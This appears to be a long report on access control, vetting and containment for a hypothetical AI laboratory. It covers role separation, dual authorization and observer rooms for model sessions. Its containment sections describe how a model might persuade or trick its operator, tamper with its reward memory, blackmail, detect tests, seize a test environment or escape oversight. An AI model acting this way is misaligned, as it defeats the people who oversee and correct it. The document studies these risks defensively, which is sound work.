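A laboratory can treat doors as objects, just like files, and control access to both with one pair of lists. If the badge system and the file system have separate lists, someone who changes teams may lose access to her old team's files but still be able to enter its room.

In the hypothetical laboratory, 100 people work with the unreleased model as model users, weights researchers, trainers or custodians. All of them except the 50 model users can read the weights. Another 16 people outside the research staff sign programs, approve releases, manage roles or audit the records.

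| Role | Holders | Doors | Files and commands | May not also be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model user | 50 | Terminal rooms | Converse with the model; write code on the wider isolated network | Role administrator, auditor |
| Weights researcher | 25 | Terminal rooms | As model user, plus submit programs that read the weights | Program signer, role administrator, auditor |
| Trainer | 15 | Terminal rooms | As weights researcher, plus submit programs that change the weights | Program signer, release approver, role administrator, auditor |
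| Custodian | 10 | Terminal rooms and the Weight Enclave | Read, copy or move the weights, with a second person's approval | Program signer, release approver, role administrator, auditor |
| Program signer | 6 | Signing room | Sign programs for the enclave; no access to weights | Any other role |
| Release approver | 4 | Terminal rooms | Read test results; approve a release jointly with another approver | Trainer, custodian, program signer, role administrator, auditor |
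| Role administrator | 3 | Administration room | Add people to existing roles; no access to the model | Any other role |
| Auditor | 3 | Records room | Read every log; change nothing | Any other role |
| AI agent | 1,000 copies | None | Run experiments on confined machines; query the model | Any role that signs, approves or assigns |

Trainers should not make release decisions, and neither should others who can alter the released model. A program signer could approve a training program with a hidden function, and a custodian could substitute a different copy of the weights, so neither may approve releases under the table. Each approval should also identify the exact version that the laboratory tested, using a code computed from the file, so that a later substitution can be detected.

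A laboratory should closely control its role administrators, because anyone who can edit the role lists can give themselves any permission. Sandhu and colleagues describe mainframe systems in which a security officer could change permissions but not use the resources, while an auditor could read the records. They also cite a NIST study of 28 organisations, which found it desirable to let administrators add people to existing roles without letting them create roles or change what a role allows. In the invented laboratory, two administrators should have to agree before anyone becomes a trainer, custodian, signer or release approver.

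Tables like this only work if someone checks the permissions behind the role names, because two roles with harmless titles may together allow a person to change a model and release it. The software should therefore combine all the permissions a person could have across her roles and look for forbidden combinations.

### AI agents as holders of permissions

Sandhu and colleagues defined a user as a human being but noted that the concept could also cover "intelligent autonomous agents". Laboratories now need this broader definition because models write and run experiments themselves. The easy way to set up such an agent is to let it log in as the researcher who started it, but this gives the agent all her permissions, and the log records its actions as hers.

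An AI agent should have its own identity and a narrow role. When it works for a person, it should be able to do only what both its role and that person's role allow. Otherwise a model user could ask an agent with wider permissions to fetch something the user is not allowed to open.

Copies of one model should count as a single user under separation of duties. If one copy writes a program and another approves it, both may have the same hidden fault or respond to the same malicious instruction, so the second copy's approval adds little protection. An agent can still help a human reviewer by pointing out suspicious code, but the hypothetical laboratory should not let it give either approval when two are required.

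### Five levels of vetting

Role tables limit what people can do, while vetting is meant to establish how far to trust them. Thiergart and colleagues assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for people who look after model weights. The laboratory reviews each position's level at least once a year.

| Level | Background check | Obligations added at this level |
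|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Detailed disclosure form | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Detailed disclosure form | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the person and with references | Notice of travel; acknowledgement of dual authorization |
| SenL-5 | The form, plus interviews with the person and with references | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

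The form is a private version of the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, a modest difference given how much more damage a custodian can do. Monitoring varies much more. At the two lowest levels it consists of periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, while at SenL-5 the company intensively monitors how staff use restricted systems.

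The draft permits provisional access, with additional safeguards, for new staff who want to start before their checks are complete. If the hypothetical laboratory hires 20 model staff a year and checks take three months, about five people will be waiting at any time. They could work on older models in the meantime.

### What private vetting can miss

Thiergart and colleagues describe their levels as the closest a private company can feasibly come to government clearances. A company can check public records and interview references, but it can't search intelligence files.

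State law can also restrict how a company vets candidates. A California statute applies when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), published in the American law and policy journal *Just Security*, explains that the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which campaigns against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence. In his view, a company shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. That is a real difficulty, but the right to request the report also helps an innocent candidate correct a mistake.

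In June 2026, a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to build security partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting. Just Security suggests that the government could withhold sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. This would avoid some of the legal problems, but the company might have to refuse someone access without knowing why.

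Government vetting is not reliable enough to be the only basis for granting access. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, passed two polygraph tests during that time. Someone who was honest when hired may also later run into debt, receive a threat or change her mind about her employer.

When spies are rare, even a fairly good check flags mostly innocent people. Suppose that ten of 1,000 candidates are compromised, and that vetting catches 70 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of innocent candidates. It would flag seven compromised candidates and about 50 innocent ones. Vetting would still be useful, because the proportion of compromised people would fall from 1 percent of all candidates to 0.3 percent of those who pass. But a flag should lead to a closer look rather than automatic rejection, since about seven in eight of the people flagged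 would be innocent.

### Why ordinary researchers need the highest level

The SL5 draft's escort rule is awkward for staff who never touch the weights. Every terminal on the isolated network is in a Red Zone, so a researcher who only writes code there needs either SenL-5, a clearance meant for weight custodians, or a constant escort who holds it. A researcher with SenL-4 still needs the escort. Thiergart and colleagues leave detailed definitions and unusual cases to a separate framework document.

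Suppose each of the invented laboratory's 100 model staff spends 30 hours a week inside, and one escort can watch five people. If only the ten custodians hold SenL-5, the other 90 people need 540 hours of escorting a week. The custodians work 400 hours a week in total, so they couldn't cover this even if they did nothing else. If all 50 people who can read weights hold SenL-5, the other 50 need 300 hours of escorting a week. Each holder would then spend six hours a week escorting, unable to concentrate on their own work.

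Alternatively, the laboratory could vet all 100 people to SenL-5. It would then repeat about 92 of these checks a year instead of nine, and all 100 would face restrictions after leaving. Those restrictions may put off good candidates, and California voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

If the laboratory clears all 100 people to SenL-5, it must keep clearance separate from permission. All 100 could enter without an escort, but only ten would have the custodian role. Similarly, a cleared government official still needs a reason to see a particular document. Without that separation, clearing people to avoid escorting them would also give 90 more people the power to copy the model.

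It would be better to change the draft's rule for terminal rooms that store nothing. People at SenL-4 have already had interviews, so the laboratory could let them work in those rooms unescorted as long as nobody is alone. The building that holds the weights would still require SenL-5. An insider in a terminal room could still tamper with a machine or memorise a method, but an escort watching five screens might well miss both.

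### Two people for a dangerous act

Because vetting will miss some people, Thiergart and colleagues also rely on controls that need a second person. Two-person integrity means nobody is alone in a protected area. Dual authorization means a sensitive operation runs only if two authorised people approve it. A laboratory needs both, because someone can copy a file without a colleague in the same room noticing, and two people can approve a command from separate rooms where each is alone.

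The draft calls for laboratories to use dual authorization, especially for operations on protected models and their encryption keys. When an operation involves weights, at least one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian, but the other may have a lower level. Software can enforce the rule by waiting for two approvals, but an attacker who controls that software could remove the check.

Splitting the encryption key is stronger. In the simplest method, a computer generates a random string A as long as the key K, and computes a second string B so that:

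K = A ⊕ B

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. One custodian holds A and another holds B. Neither string alone reveals anything about the key. Other methods give each of ten custodians a different share and let any two of them rebuild the key, so the laboratory can still recover it when a custodian is ill.

The number of custodians strongly affects how much protection this gives. If each of n people is independently compromised with probability p, the chances are:

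P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The table assumes that p is 1 percent, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Custodians | At least one compromised | At least two compromised | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 45 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% | 1,225 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 26.4% | 4,950 |

Dual authorization and a small group of custodians protect the weights much better together than either does alone. Cutting the group from 50 to 10 makes theft about four times less likely if one compromised custodian can copy them alone, and about 21 times less likely if copying requires any two.

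The risk also depends on who chooses the pair. The chance that both members of a randomly assigned pair are compromised is 1 percent of 1 percent, or 0.01 percent. When custodians choose their own partners, two compromised people can choose each other, so the 0.4 or 8.9 percent in the table applies.

Random assignment of approvers can fail if people can resubmit requests. Suppose two of 50 custodians are working together, and one of them submits a request. The computer picks her accomplice as the second approver one time in 49. If she cancels the request whenever it picks someone else and submits a new one the next working day, she has an even chance of getting her accomplice within about seven weeks. The system should keep the same approver when someone resubmits a request, and auditors should look into repeated cancellations.

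Careless approval may be a bigger problem than conspiracy. If honest approvers accept one request in ten without reading it, the chance that a randomly assigned pair lets a compromised requester through rises from 0.01 percent to about 0.11 percent. The laboratory can measure carelessness by occasionally submitting a request that any attentive person would reject. If approvers accept many of these, they probably need fewer requests or more time for each one.

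### When compromised people know each other

The calculation above assumes that one person's recruitment doesn't make another's more likely. Spies and criminals have good reasons to recruit several employees together. A recruited employee can recommend a friend for a job or tell her handler which colleague is in debt. A thief who steals the vetting files learns everyone's weaknesses at once. Employees may also act together without an outside recruiter, for example because they object to the company's plans for the model.

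Suppose each custodian still has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, but if one is, a close colleague has a 20 percent chance of being compromised too. The chance that both are compromised is then 0.2 percent, 20 times what it would be if the risks were independent. The system should therefore pair people from different teams who have different managers and were hired at different times. It should never pair relatives or partners. Rotating the duty also makes it harder for two people to collude, and NIST suggests it for this reason.

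The 1 percent figure may be too low against a determined state. RAND's estimate of a more than 80 percent chance of planting a job candidate applies to average technology companies, not vetted custodians. But if a state did have an 80 percent chance of compromising at least one of ten custodians, its chance with each would be about 15 percent. It would then have about a 46 percent chance of compromising at least two, even if recruitment were independent. Against such an attacker, the laboratory also needs the bandwidth limit and searches at the door, because those still work when both approvers are dishonest.

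### Old permissions, emergency access and shared accounts

Role systems tend to get looser over time. When someone changes teams, her new manager asks for the permissions she needs, but nobody has an urgent reason to remove the old ones. If 20 of the hypothetical laboratory's 100 model staff change roles each year and keep their previous ones, the laboratory will have 60 unnecessary role assignments after three years. Some of these may give one person a combination of roles that the role table forbids.

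The simplest remedy is to remove all of a person's old roles when they transfer, before adding new ones. The laboratory can also withdraw permissions that people have not used in the past three months. Managers should confirm each remaining assignment every quarter. Since busy managers often approve the whole list, an auditor could add a fictitious employee with two roles that no one may hold together and see whether anyone objects.

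Many organisations keep a powerful account for emergencies when normal approvals are unavailable. According to the NIST text in the SL5 draft, dual authorization can be risky when public safety depends on an immediate response. One person should therefore be able to stop a model or cut a connection, but copying the weights or lowering a safeguard should still require two people, however urgent the situation seems. The laboratory can avoid most urgent copying by making backups in advance.

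Keeping two custodians in the building at all hours would take 336 of the 400 hours that the hypothetical laboratory's ten custodians work each week. Having repair engineers on site and two custodians on call would be more practical. Using the emergency account should alert the security team at once, and the password should stop working after a few hours. Auditors should then compare what the person did with the reason she gave. If the same team uses the account every month, its normal roles probably lack a permission it needs.

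Shared accounts undermine other access controls. In the model of Sandhu and colleagues, each session belongs to exactly one user, but an operations team may find it easier to use one login for every shift. The log then shows what the account did but not who was using it. Someone who knows two colleagues' passwords can also give both approvals in a dual authorization. Personal hardware keys make sharing harder, though people can lend those too. Auditors should look for accounts that are active at two terminals at once or in use around the clock.

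These reviews need records that cover the whole period under review. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* proposes keeping entry logs for 90 days, which is enough to investigate a recent break-in but not slow theft by an employee, which may continue for more than a year. The hypothetical laboratory should keep door, session and role records for at least the 13 months between two SenL-5 checks, so that whoever does the second check can see everything since the first.

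### When the government restricts access by nationality

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order included foreign nationals inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. According to Just Security, it had no way to screen users by nationality.

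The order relied on the deemed export rules, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company disputed the danger, arguing that the method had found only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The department removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. The letter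 quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) expressly included deemed exports.

The restrictions lasted 18 days, but the government could impose similar ones on another model. A role table normally records people's jobs but not their nationality or immigration status, so a laboratory may not know which employees such an order affects. National Law Review warns that, in addition to direct logins, companies may have to control internal tools and autonomous agents that pass requests to a restricted model. When an affected employee loses access, the laboratory also has to revoke the access of any agent working for her.

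Suppose such an order covers 40 of the invented laboratory's 100 model staff, including four of its ten custodians. The remaining six custodians can form 15 pairs instead of 45, which is inconvenient but workable. If the order also covers five of the six program signers, one person has to approve every program for the enclave. The laboratory should train stand-ins for each role so that work can continue safely. Otherwise, managers will be tempted to give one person two roles that are separate in the table.

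One reason to consider nationality when granting access is that a government can put pressure on its citizens abroad, especially if their families still live at home. Nationality is also much easier to check than loyalty. But a nationality rule doesn't protect against a citizen who takes a bribe, and it could exclude a large part of the field. Just Security cites an estimate that, in July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. An export rule must affect a smaller share, since many of those people are now citizens or permanent residents.

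Just Security recommends checking a person's contacts and conduct, such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing financial ties there. These indicate risk better than nationality does. The checks would become stricter as access increased, and would be strictest for people who can move weights or disable a model's safeguards. Private companies struggle to obtain this kind of information, however, so the checks would work best with the government help promised in June.

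The companies would also have to log the prompts to an internal model and its outputs. A model can produce export-controlled information that was never in any file, so a record of opened files would not include it.

Some employees would still need a licence. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while it is pending. Chinese nationals face the greatest difficulty, because the exceptions for citizens of partner countries don't cover them and the separate rules on military technology set a policy of refusing them licences. Just Security suggests keeping these employees out of tests designed to draw weapons-related information from a model, but letting them use the model for other work. In the invented laboratory, weapons testing would then move from the model user role to a separate role.

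## Rooms where one person uses the model and another watches

Role tables and dual authorization limit what a person can do with a model, but they don't reveal whether the model is persuading that person. Over a long conversation, a capable model might get an employee with a clean record to copy out a page of code, run a program she hasn't read or carry a message outside. One precaution would be to divide the room with a glass wall. An operator works with the model on one side, and an observer on the other watches the operator and can end the session.

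### A window inside a sealed room

The glass wall is a possible design but not an established practice. A windowless Red Zone can include one because the glass is an interior partition with protected space on both sides. The observer therefore enters through the same mantrap as the operator, needs the same vetting and leaves her phone in the same lockers.

Watching through glass also complies with the SL5 draft's ban on cameras and microphones in Red Zones. Glass needs no network connection, and the model can't take it over.

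If the observer should not read the conversation, the operator can sit facing the glass with the back of her screen towards it. The observer then sees her face, her hands and a desk without drawers, but may still be able to read the screen from its reflection. In 2008, researchers at Saarland University used a telescope to read screens reflected in teapots and spectacles. The wall behind the operator should be matt, and before the room is used, someone should sit in the observer's chair and try to read a test page on the screen.

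Laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs offer a partial precedent. American biosafety guidance requires any windows in them to be sealed and break-resistant, and a colleague outside can see whether a worker in a protective suit has collapsed. But information, unlike germs, can pass through a sealed window. The observer in an AI facility also has a harder job, because a laboratory worker wants the person outside to notice that something is wrong, while an operator whom a model has persuaded may try to look normal.

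### Double oversight

The closest documented proposal is "double oversight", from *Boxing AIs*, a set of guidelines that Segerie and Feuillade-Montixi wrote at a hackathon. One person talks to the AI in an isolated room that contains only a computer, and the laboratory records the whole interaction. A supervisor outside monitors what that person does but has no access to the conversation. The supervisor can cut the computer's connection at any sign of suspicious behaviour.

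The proposal is meant for the period before a laboratory has fully measured what an advanced model can do, especially how persuasive it is. The operator should be trained to recognise and resist persuasion, and should have minimal access to the model's code and data. Ideally she should not belong to the development team, so that if the model influences her, it can't reach its developers through her. Segerie and Feuillade-Montixi also want laboratories to screen candidates for psychological resistance and to limit how long anyone talks to the model.

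The supervisor doesn't see the conversation because a person who never reads the model's words is much harder for the model to persuade. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, an essay from a 2022 training programme for safety researchers, argues that every channel that lets researchers study a model also lets the model influence them, so each extra person who reads its output is another possible point of failure. The essay recommends considering how much researchers learn from a test per bit of output. An automated test that returns a single percentage gives a model far less opportunity to manipulate anyone than a week of reading transcripts does.

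Segerie and Feuillade-Montixi give double oversight one paragraph in the guidelines and report no trial of it. They accept that containment may not scale and that a sufficiently intelligent system might persuade any group of people to help it. They make the more modest claim that containment is easier to achieve than alignment, particularly for systems of roughly human intelligence.

### How easily a model might persuade its operator

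In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donations are the more relevant result for a secure facility, because people gave up something of their own. The result may not carry over to breaking a security rule, which can end a career, whereas most people approve of giving money. These findings are a reason to worry about the operator, but they don't show how likely she is to help a model escape.

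Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer testing the LaMDA model, became convinced that it was "a sweet kid". He shared confidential information about it, invited a lawyer to represent it and lost his job. A 2022 essay about the case attributes his belief to accident, since LaMDA probably had no plan to persuade him.

Lemoine's case also shows a limit of the glass wall. He could do all of those things away from the terminal, so an observer might have seen only a man typing. An observer can stop what an operator does during a session, but persuasion may take effect days later. Someone other than the observer should interview the operator after the session and again a week later, and ask whether she has changed her mind about the model or the laboratory's rules.

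Repeated contact with a model doesn't necessarily make people easier to persuade. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described an experiment in which participants became less persuaded by a language model as the experiment went on, possibly because they had learned to recognise its style. This is a reason to prefer experienced operators, although a new model may have a different style or adapt to the person it is talking to.

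In informal AI-box role-plays, people playing the AI have talked some gatekeepers into releasing them, though Yudkowsky, who ran the first two, calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### Earlier designs for containing an AI

Earlier researchers considered restricting the conversation itself. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) pointed out that the tests that would show whether a system is safe to test may themselves be unsafe. A system that detects a test may try to pass it even if it lacks the property being tested, or may try to take control of the test environment.

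One proposal lists six requirements for a container. It should block unintended ways of communicating, keep the system from altering its own logs, and run checks that halt the system if something goes wrong. Researchers should be able to repeat a test exactly and restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards. Separate tests should not be able to exchange information. An air gap helps with outside communication but does little for the other requirements, so a glass-walled room on an isolated network would still need other measures to meet most of them.

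Babcock and colleagues suggested that nobody should hold two-way conversations with an untrusted system above some level of intelligence, and that at a still higher level even its log files would need careful handling. They classed containment as light, medium or heavy according to how much it hinders development. An existing proposal to let a system answer only a few multiple-choice questions is heavy. By the same measure, a glass-walled room would probably be medium if used for occasional tests and heavy if every conversation had to take place in one.

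More recent work builds some of the barriers into the computer. James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali have proposed Guillotine, a hypervisor (a program that runs other software inside a confined environment). According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), it combines an air gap, hardware enforcement and fail-safes like those of a nuclear power plant. The design would protect the machine but not stop the model from talking to its operator.

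Yampolskiy later became more pessimistic about confinement. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) concludes that it is unlikely to succeed and cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm people. No procedure can therefore guarantee containment by making that decision. But the proof concerns arbitrary programs, and a laboratory can cut a cable without first calculating what the model would have done, so the result is a weak argument against a room with a cutoff switch.

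### The sealed room of Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to remove the system's reason for influencing the outside world. Their theoretical system, BoMAI, learns from rewards. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its text, types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Each period of work is an episode. The argument runs as follows:

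1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.
2. While the door is closed, nothing BoMAI does can affect the world outside.
3. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn a reward of zero.
4. By the time BoMAI can affect the outside world, it can therefore no longer change any reward it is trying to obtain. Power outside the room is useless to it.

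At step j of an episode with m steps, numbered from 0, BoMAI maximises the expected value of:

r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_(m−1)

Here r_j is the reward at step j. Nothing that happens after the door opens can add to this sum. BoMAI might be able to persuade the operator to do something once he leaves, but that would not increase its reward for the current episode.

Cohen and colleagues point out that BoMAI may not model its reward the way the argument assumes. The computer stores each reward in memory, and BoMAI might treat whatever that memory eventually holds as its true reward. It would then have an incentive to affect the outside world, and might trick the operator into starting a process that later tampers with the memory.

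Their answer is to make the system favour models of the world in which nothing outside the room changes during an episode. BoMAI considers many possible models and gives each a starting weight. If a model needs ℓ units of memory to predict what happens during an episode, the weight is proportional to:

β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one-half, a model that needs ten extra units starts with about a thousandth of the weight, other things being equal. Cohen and colleagues assume that simulating the outside world as well as the room takes more memory. With a severe enough penalty, BoMAI should then probably reject the dangerous models eventually.

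The proof doesn't establish how the system behaves before "eventually". Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the system would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Their evidence for the memory assumption comes from a small comparison of game-playing programs, and they don't claim it settles the question. They also call BoMAI "wildly intractable", because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over. The proof therefore doesn't cover the models that laboratories use today.

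The claim that nothing leaves the room also depends on a highly unusual building. In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and another concrete box with a radio shield. He types by blocking laser beams. If air enters either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and explosives destroy the structure. Cohen and colleagues think a large company could afford this and that the operator would face less risk than a coal miner.

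The design makes three assumptions about physics. The first is that information can travel only through light, gravitational waves, packets of matter, or waves in matter such as sound. The second is that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction with his body and clothes. The third is that he can't control any emission of particles that have mass and pass through glass.

These may be less safe than they sound, because a system much more intelligent than its designers might understand physics better than they do, and nobody can list the channels that science hasn't discovered. A defender can reply that an unknown channel a person could operate with bare hands is very improbable, and that BoMAI would have little reason to look for one. That reply is only partly satisfying, because BoMAI lacks a reason to influence the outside only if the room really is sealed. Cohen and colleagues also leave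 open a more ordinary engineering problem, which is how to design a solid support for the glass box that carries almost no vibration.

BoMAI could also try blackmail, threatening to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. However, they accept that he might act for it unknowingly, for example by taking home a useful program that would carry out the threat. He could prevent this by discarding everything from the session, but he would lose the useful work as well.

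*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) keeps the same room, door rule and time limit. In both versions, the glass serves the opposite purpose from an observation window. The outer walls hide the operator, whereas a glass partition lets someone watch her. If an observer can see the operator and talk to colleagues, information leaves the room during the episode and the argument fails. A designer who wanted both isolation and observation would have to seal the observer in too, and keep both people inside until the episode ended.

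The observer's switch would also affect what the model tries to do. If the model receives less reward when a session ends early, training would favor outputs that keep the observer calm, which might include requests for the operator to smile or hide what she is writing. A laboratory that trains a model on such sessions should therefore exclude the interrupted ones.

### A session from beginning to end

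Suppose an operator in the invented laboratory is about to hold one of the first conversations with a new model. She and a security officer write down that she will type questions for two hours, take no notes and stay in her chair except at the break. The observer gets this plan but not the questions. The plan makes unexpected behaviour much easier to recognise. The operator brings in no paper or storage devices and takes none out, as Volkov and colleagues propose for auditors in *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*.

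A technician restores the model to a clean state so that it can't use information about the operator from the last session. The log goes to a separate machine that neither the technician nor the model can alter. The laboratory has to decide what the observer can see before the conversation starts.

| Observer | Can notice | May miss | Exposure to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the operator | Notes, hidden devices, distress, departures from the plan | Harmful text or code on the screen | Only through the operator's behaviour |
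| Also reads the conversation live | The same signs, plus flattery, threats and strange instructions | The operator's hands, while reading | The same words as the operator, at the same time |
| Reads the log the next day | Persuasion that builds up over several sessions | Anything that needed stopping at once | The same words, but with time to think and colleagues to consult |

When it isn't known how persuasive a model is, the best arrangement is to have a blinded observer during the session and a different person read the log afterwards. If the main danger is code, it is more useful to have someone read the conversation live, because a blinded observer can't tell from the operator's face what a program does. Software could also scan the conversation and turn on a warning light without showing the observer any text. Segerie and Feuillade-Montixi suggest using language models to recognise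 manipulation in this way. As with approvals, the scanner should not be a copy of the model in the room.

The observer is also no longer blinded to the model's answers if she can hear the operator reading them aloud. The simplest solution is a soundproof partition without an intercom, since an intercom would also add a microphone. The observer can switch on a lamp every 15 minutes, and the operator answers with a hand signal they agreed on that morning. A missing or wrong signal ends the session. A correct signal doesn't prove that the operator is thinking independently, but it shows that she is still willing to follow a rule the model didn't set.

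#### One observer or several

A larger group of observers should notice more, but each person may leave the decision to act to the others. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported it. When three unsuspecting people sat together, someone reported it in only 38 percent of groups.

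Suppose a single observer notices 60 percent of incidents and acts on half of those, so she stops 30 percent. Two equally good observers who act independently would stop 51 percent. If each acts on only 30 percent of what she notices because she waits for the other, they stop 33 percent, only slightly more than one observer alone. It is therefore better to have one named observer on duty at a time. If a second person watches too, the two should sit where neither can see the other's reaction, and each should have her own switch.

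The operator is alone on her side of the glass, so a laboratory that follows two-person integrity would have to decide whether an observer on the other side counts as present. The observer can spot a hidden drive but can't seize it, so a guard should be close enough to enter within seconds.

#### What the switch does

The observer should hold the switch and need nobody's permission to use it. The switch should physically break the cable connection between the terminal and the model, so that no software fault can keep it open. But a model that has already started experiments elsewhere on the isolated network will keep running after the terminal is disconnected, so the switch should also send a command to pause the model and any agents it controls. The operator needs a switch as well, since she may be the first to notice that the conversation is affecting her.

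Restarting a session should require two people who took no part in it. Otherwise the operator could apologise, explain and persuade the observer to reconnect her. The 2022 essay on social engineering recommends time delays for important decisions, and a fixed one-day wait would suit this decision.

A switch is also slow, because the observer has to react before using it. An observer who takes ten seconds can interrupt an operator who is writing on her sleeve, but not one who presses Enter on a prepared command. The operator's role should therefore not permit any command that does irreversible harm. The observer then only has to stop actions that take time, such as copying text by hand or opening the back of a machine.

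#### How long anyone can watch

Observers lose concentration quickly. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in later half hours. When people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline in this way.

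Rare events are also easier to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A real incident in a glass-walled room would probably be much rarer than that.

Neither task is much like watching a person. A pointer's double step is over in a moment, while someone copying text may continue for minutes. However, an observer might spend weeks watching people type normally. In a later review, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews found that such monitoring is hard and stressful mental work, so telling observers to try harder is a poor remedy. Half-hour shifts are a sensible starting point, and the laboratory can adjust them after measuring how its own observers perform.

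With half-hour shifts, a two-hour session needs two observers who take turns. Ten such sessions a week at the invented laboratory would require 40 observer-hours, or one full-time job. Watching all 100 model staff for 30 hours a week would require 150 full-time observers, so the arrangement is practical only for selected work, such as first conversations, tests of persuasion and sessions with models that have reduced safeguards.

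### Observers who notice and do nothing

Even an alert observer may hesitate to act against a colleague. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, leaked secret US documents on the chat platform Discord until his arrest in April 2023. In December 2023, the US Air Force's inspector general reported that members of his unit had known he was looking at intelligence his job didn't require. Someone had seen him take notes on it, and supervisors had warned him, but he kept his access.

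According to the inspector general, some of his colleagues knew only part of the story. A smaller number knew more and deliberately did not report the full details because they feared security officials would overreact. If any of them had come forward, the leaks would probably have ended months earlier.

A blinded observer could have seen several of the warning signs in the Teixeira case, including the note-taking, which supports the idea that behaviour alone can reveal a leak. The case also shows why a laboratory can't rely on people to report what they see. Teixeira's colleagues had to decide whether to accuse someone they worked with, and they could choose how much to report.

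The switch should remove as much of that decision as possible. Pressing it ends the session without accusing anyone, and the system automatically sends the log and the time to a security officer outside the research team. The observer should come from a different team and have a different manager. The laboratory also has to tolerate false alarms, because observers will soon stop interrupting if a manager complains each time. If observers wrongly stop one session in 50, the invented laboratory loses a session about every five weeks, which is a small loss to accept so that observers don't fear looking foolish.

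### Drills that test whether observers act

A written quiz can show that observers know the rules. To find out whether they follow them, the laboratory has to stage incidents in ordinary sessions without warning the person on duty. The operator follows secret instructions, and a tester times how long the observer takes to press the switch. The drills should cover different kinds of failure:

- The operator copies text onto her hand, or slips a dummy memory card out of her sock.
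- She gives the wrong hand signal, looks distressed or keeps working after the time limit.
- A research director comes in and tells the observer to wait because the experiment is nearly finished.
- The observer presses the switch and the terminal stays on, because a technician has secretly disabled it.

The tester should stage some incidents in the last five minutes of a shift, when concentration is lowest, and record whether the observer called a manager before acting, since that delay could matter more than slow reactions. Technicians should also check that the switch paused the model's other work and did not just blank the screen.

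Frequent drills also help by letting observers see incidents more often. Airport security services use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, partly to keep screeners alert. If the hypothetical laboratory stages an incident in two of its ten weekly sessions, observers have a reason to expect one on any day.

A few successful drills prove little about how reliable observers are. If observers pass ten drills in a row, their failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 percent requires 59 passes in a row, which would take the hypothetical laboratory about seven months. The limit applies to the observers as a group, so one weak observer could go unnoticed among several good ones.

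Testing the operator requires a different exercise. Babcock and colleagues proposed putting a security researcher in the position of a contained AI to see what she could achieve. The 2022 essay adds a scoring system, in which a team of persuasion experts plays the AI and another person plays the researcher questioning it. The person playing the researcher earns points for each scientific question the team answers and loses many more if the AI escapes. The points for answers give operators a reason to engage, since one who refused would be perfectly safe but learn nothing.

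The hypothetical laboratory could run the same contest with a blinded observer, an informed observer and no observer, and compare the average scores. Some players should know how the room works, because a model may have read about it.

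## Weighing the costs against the benefits

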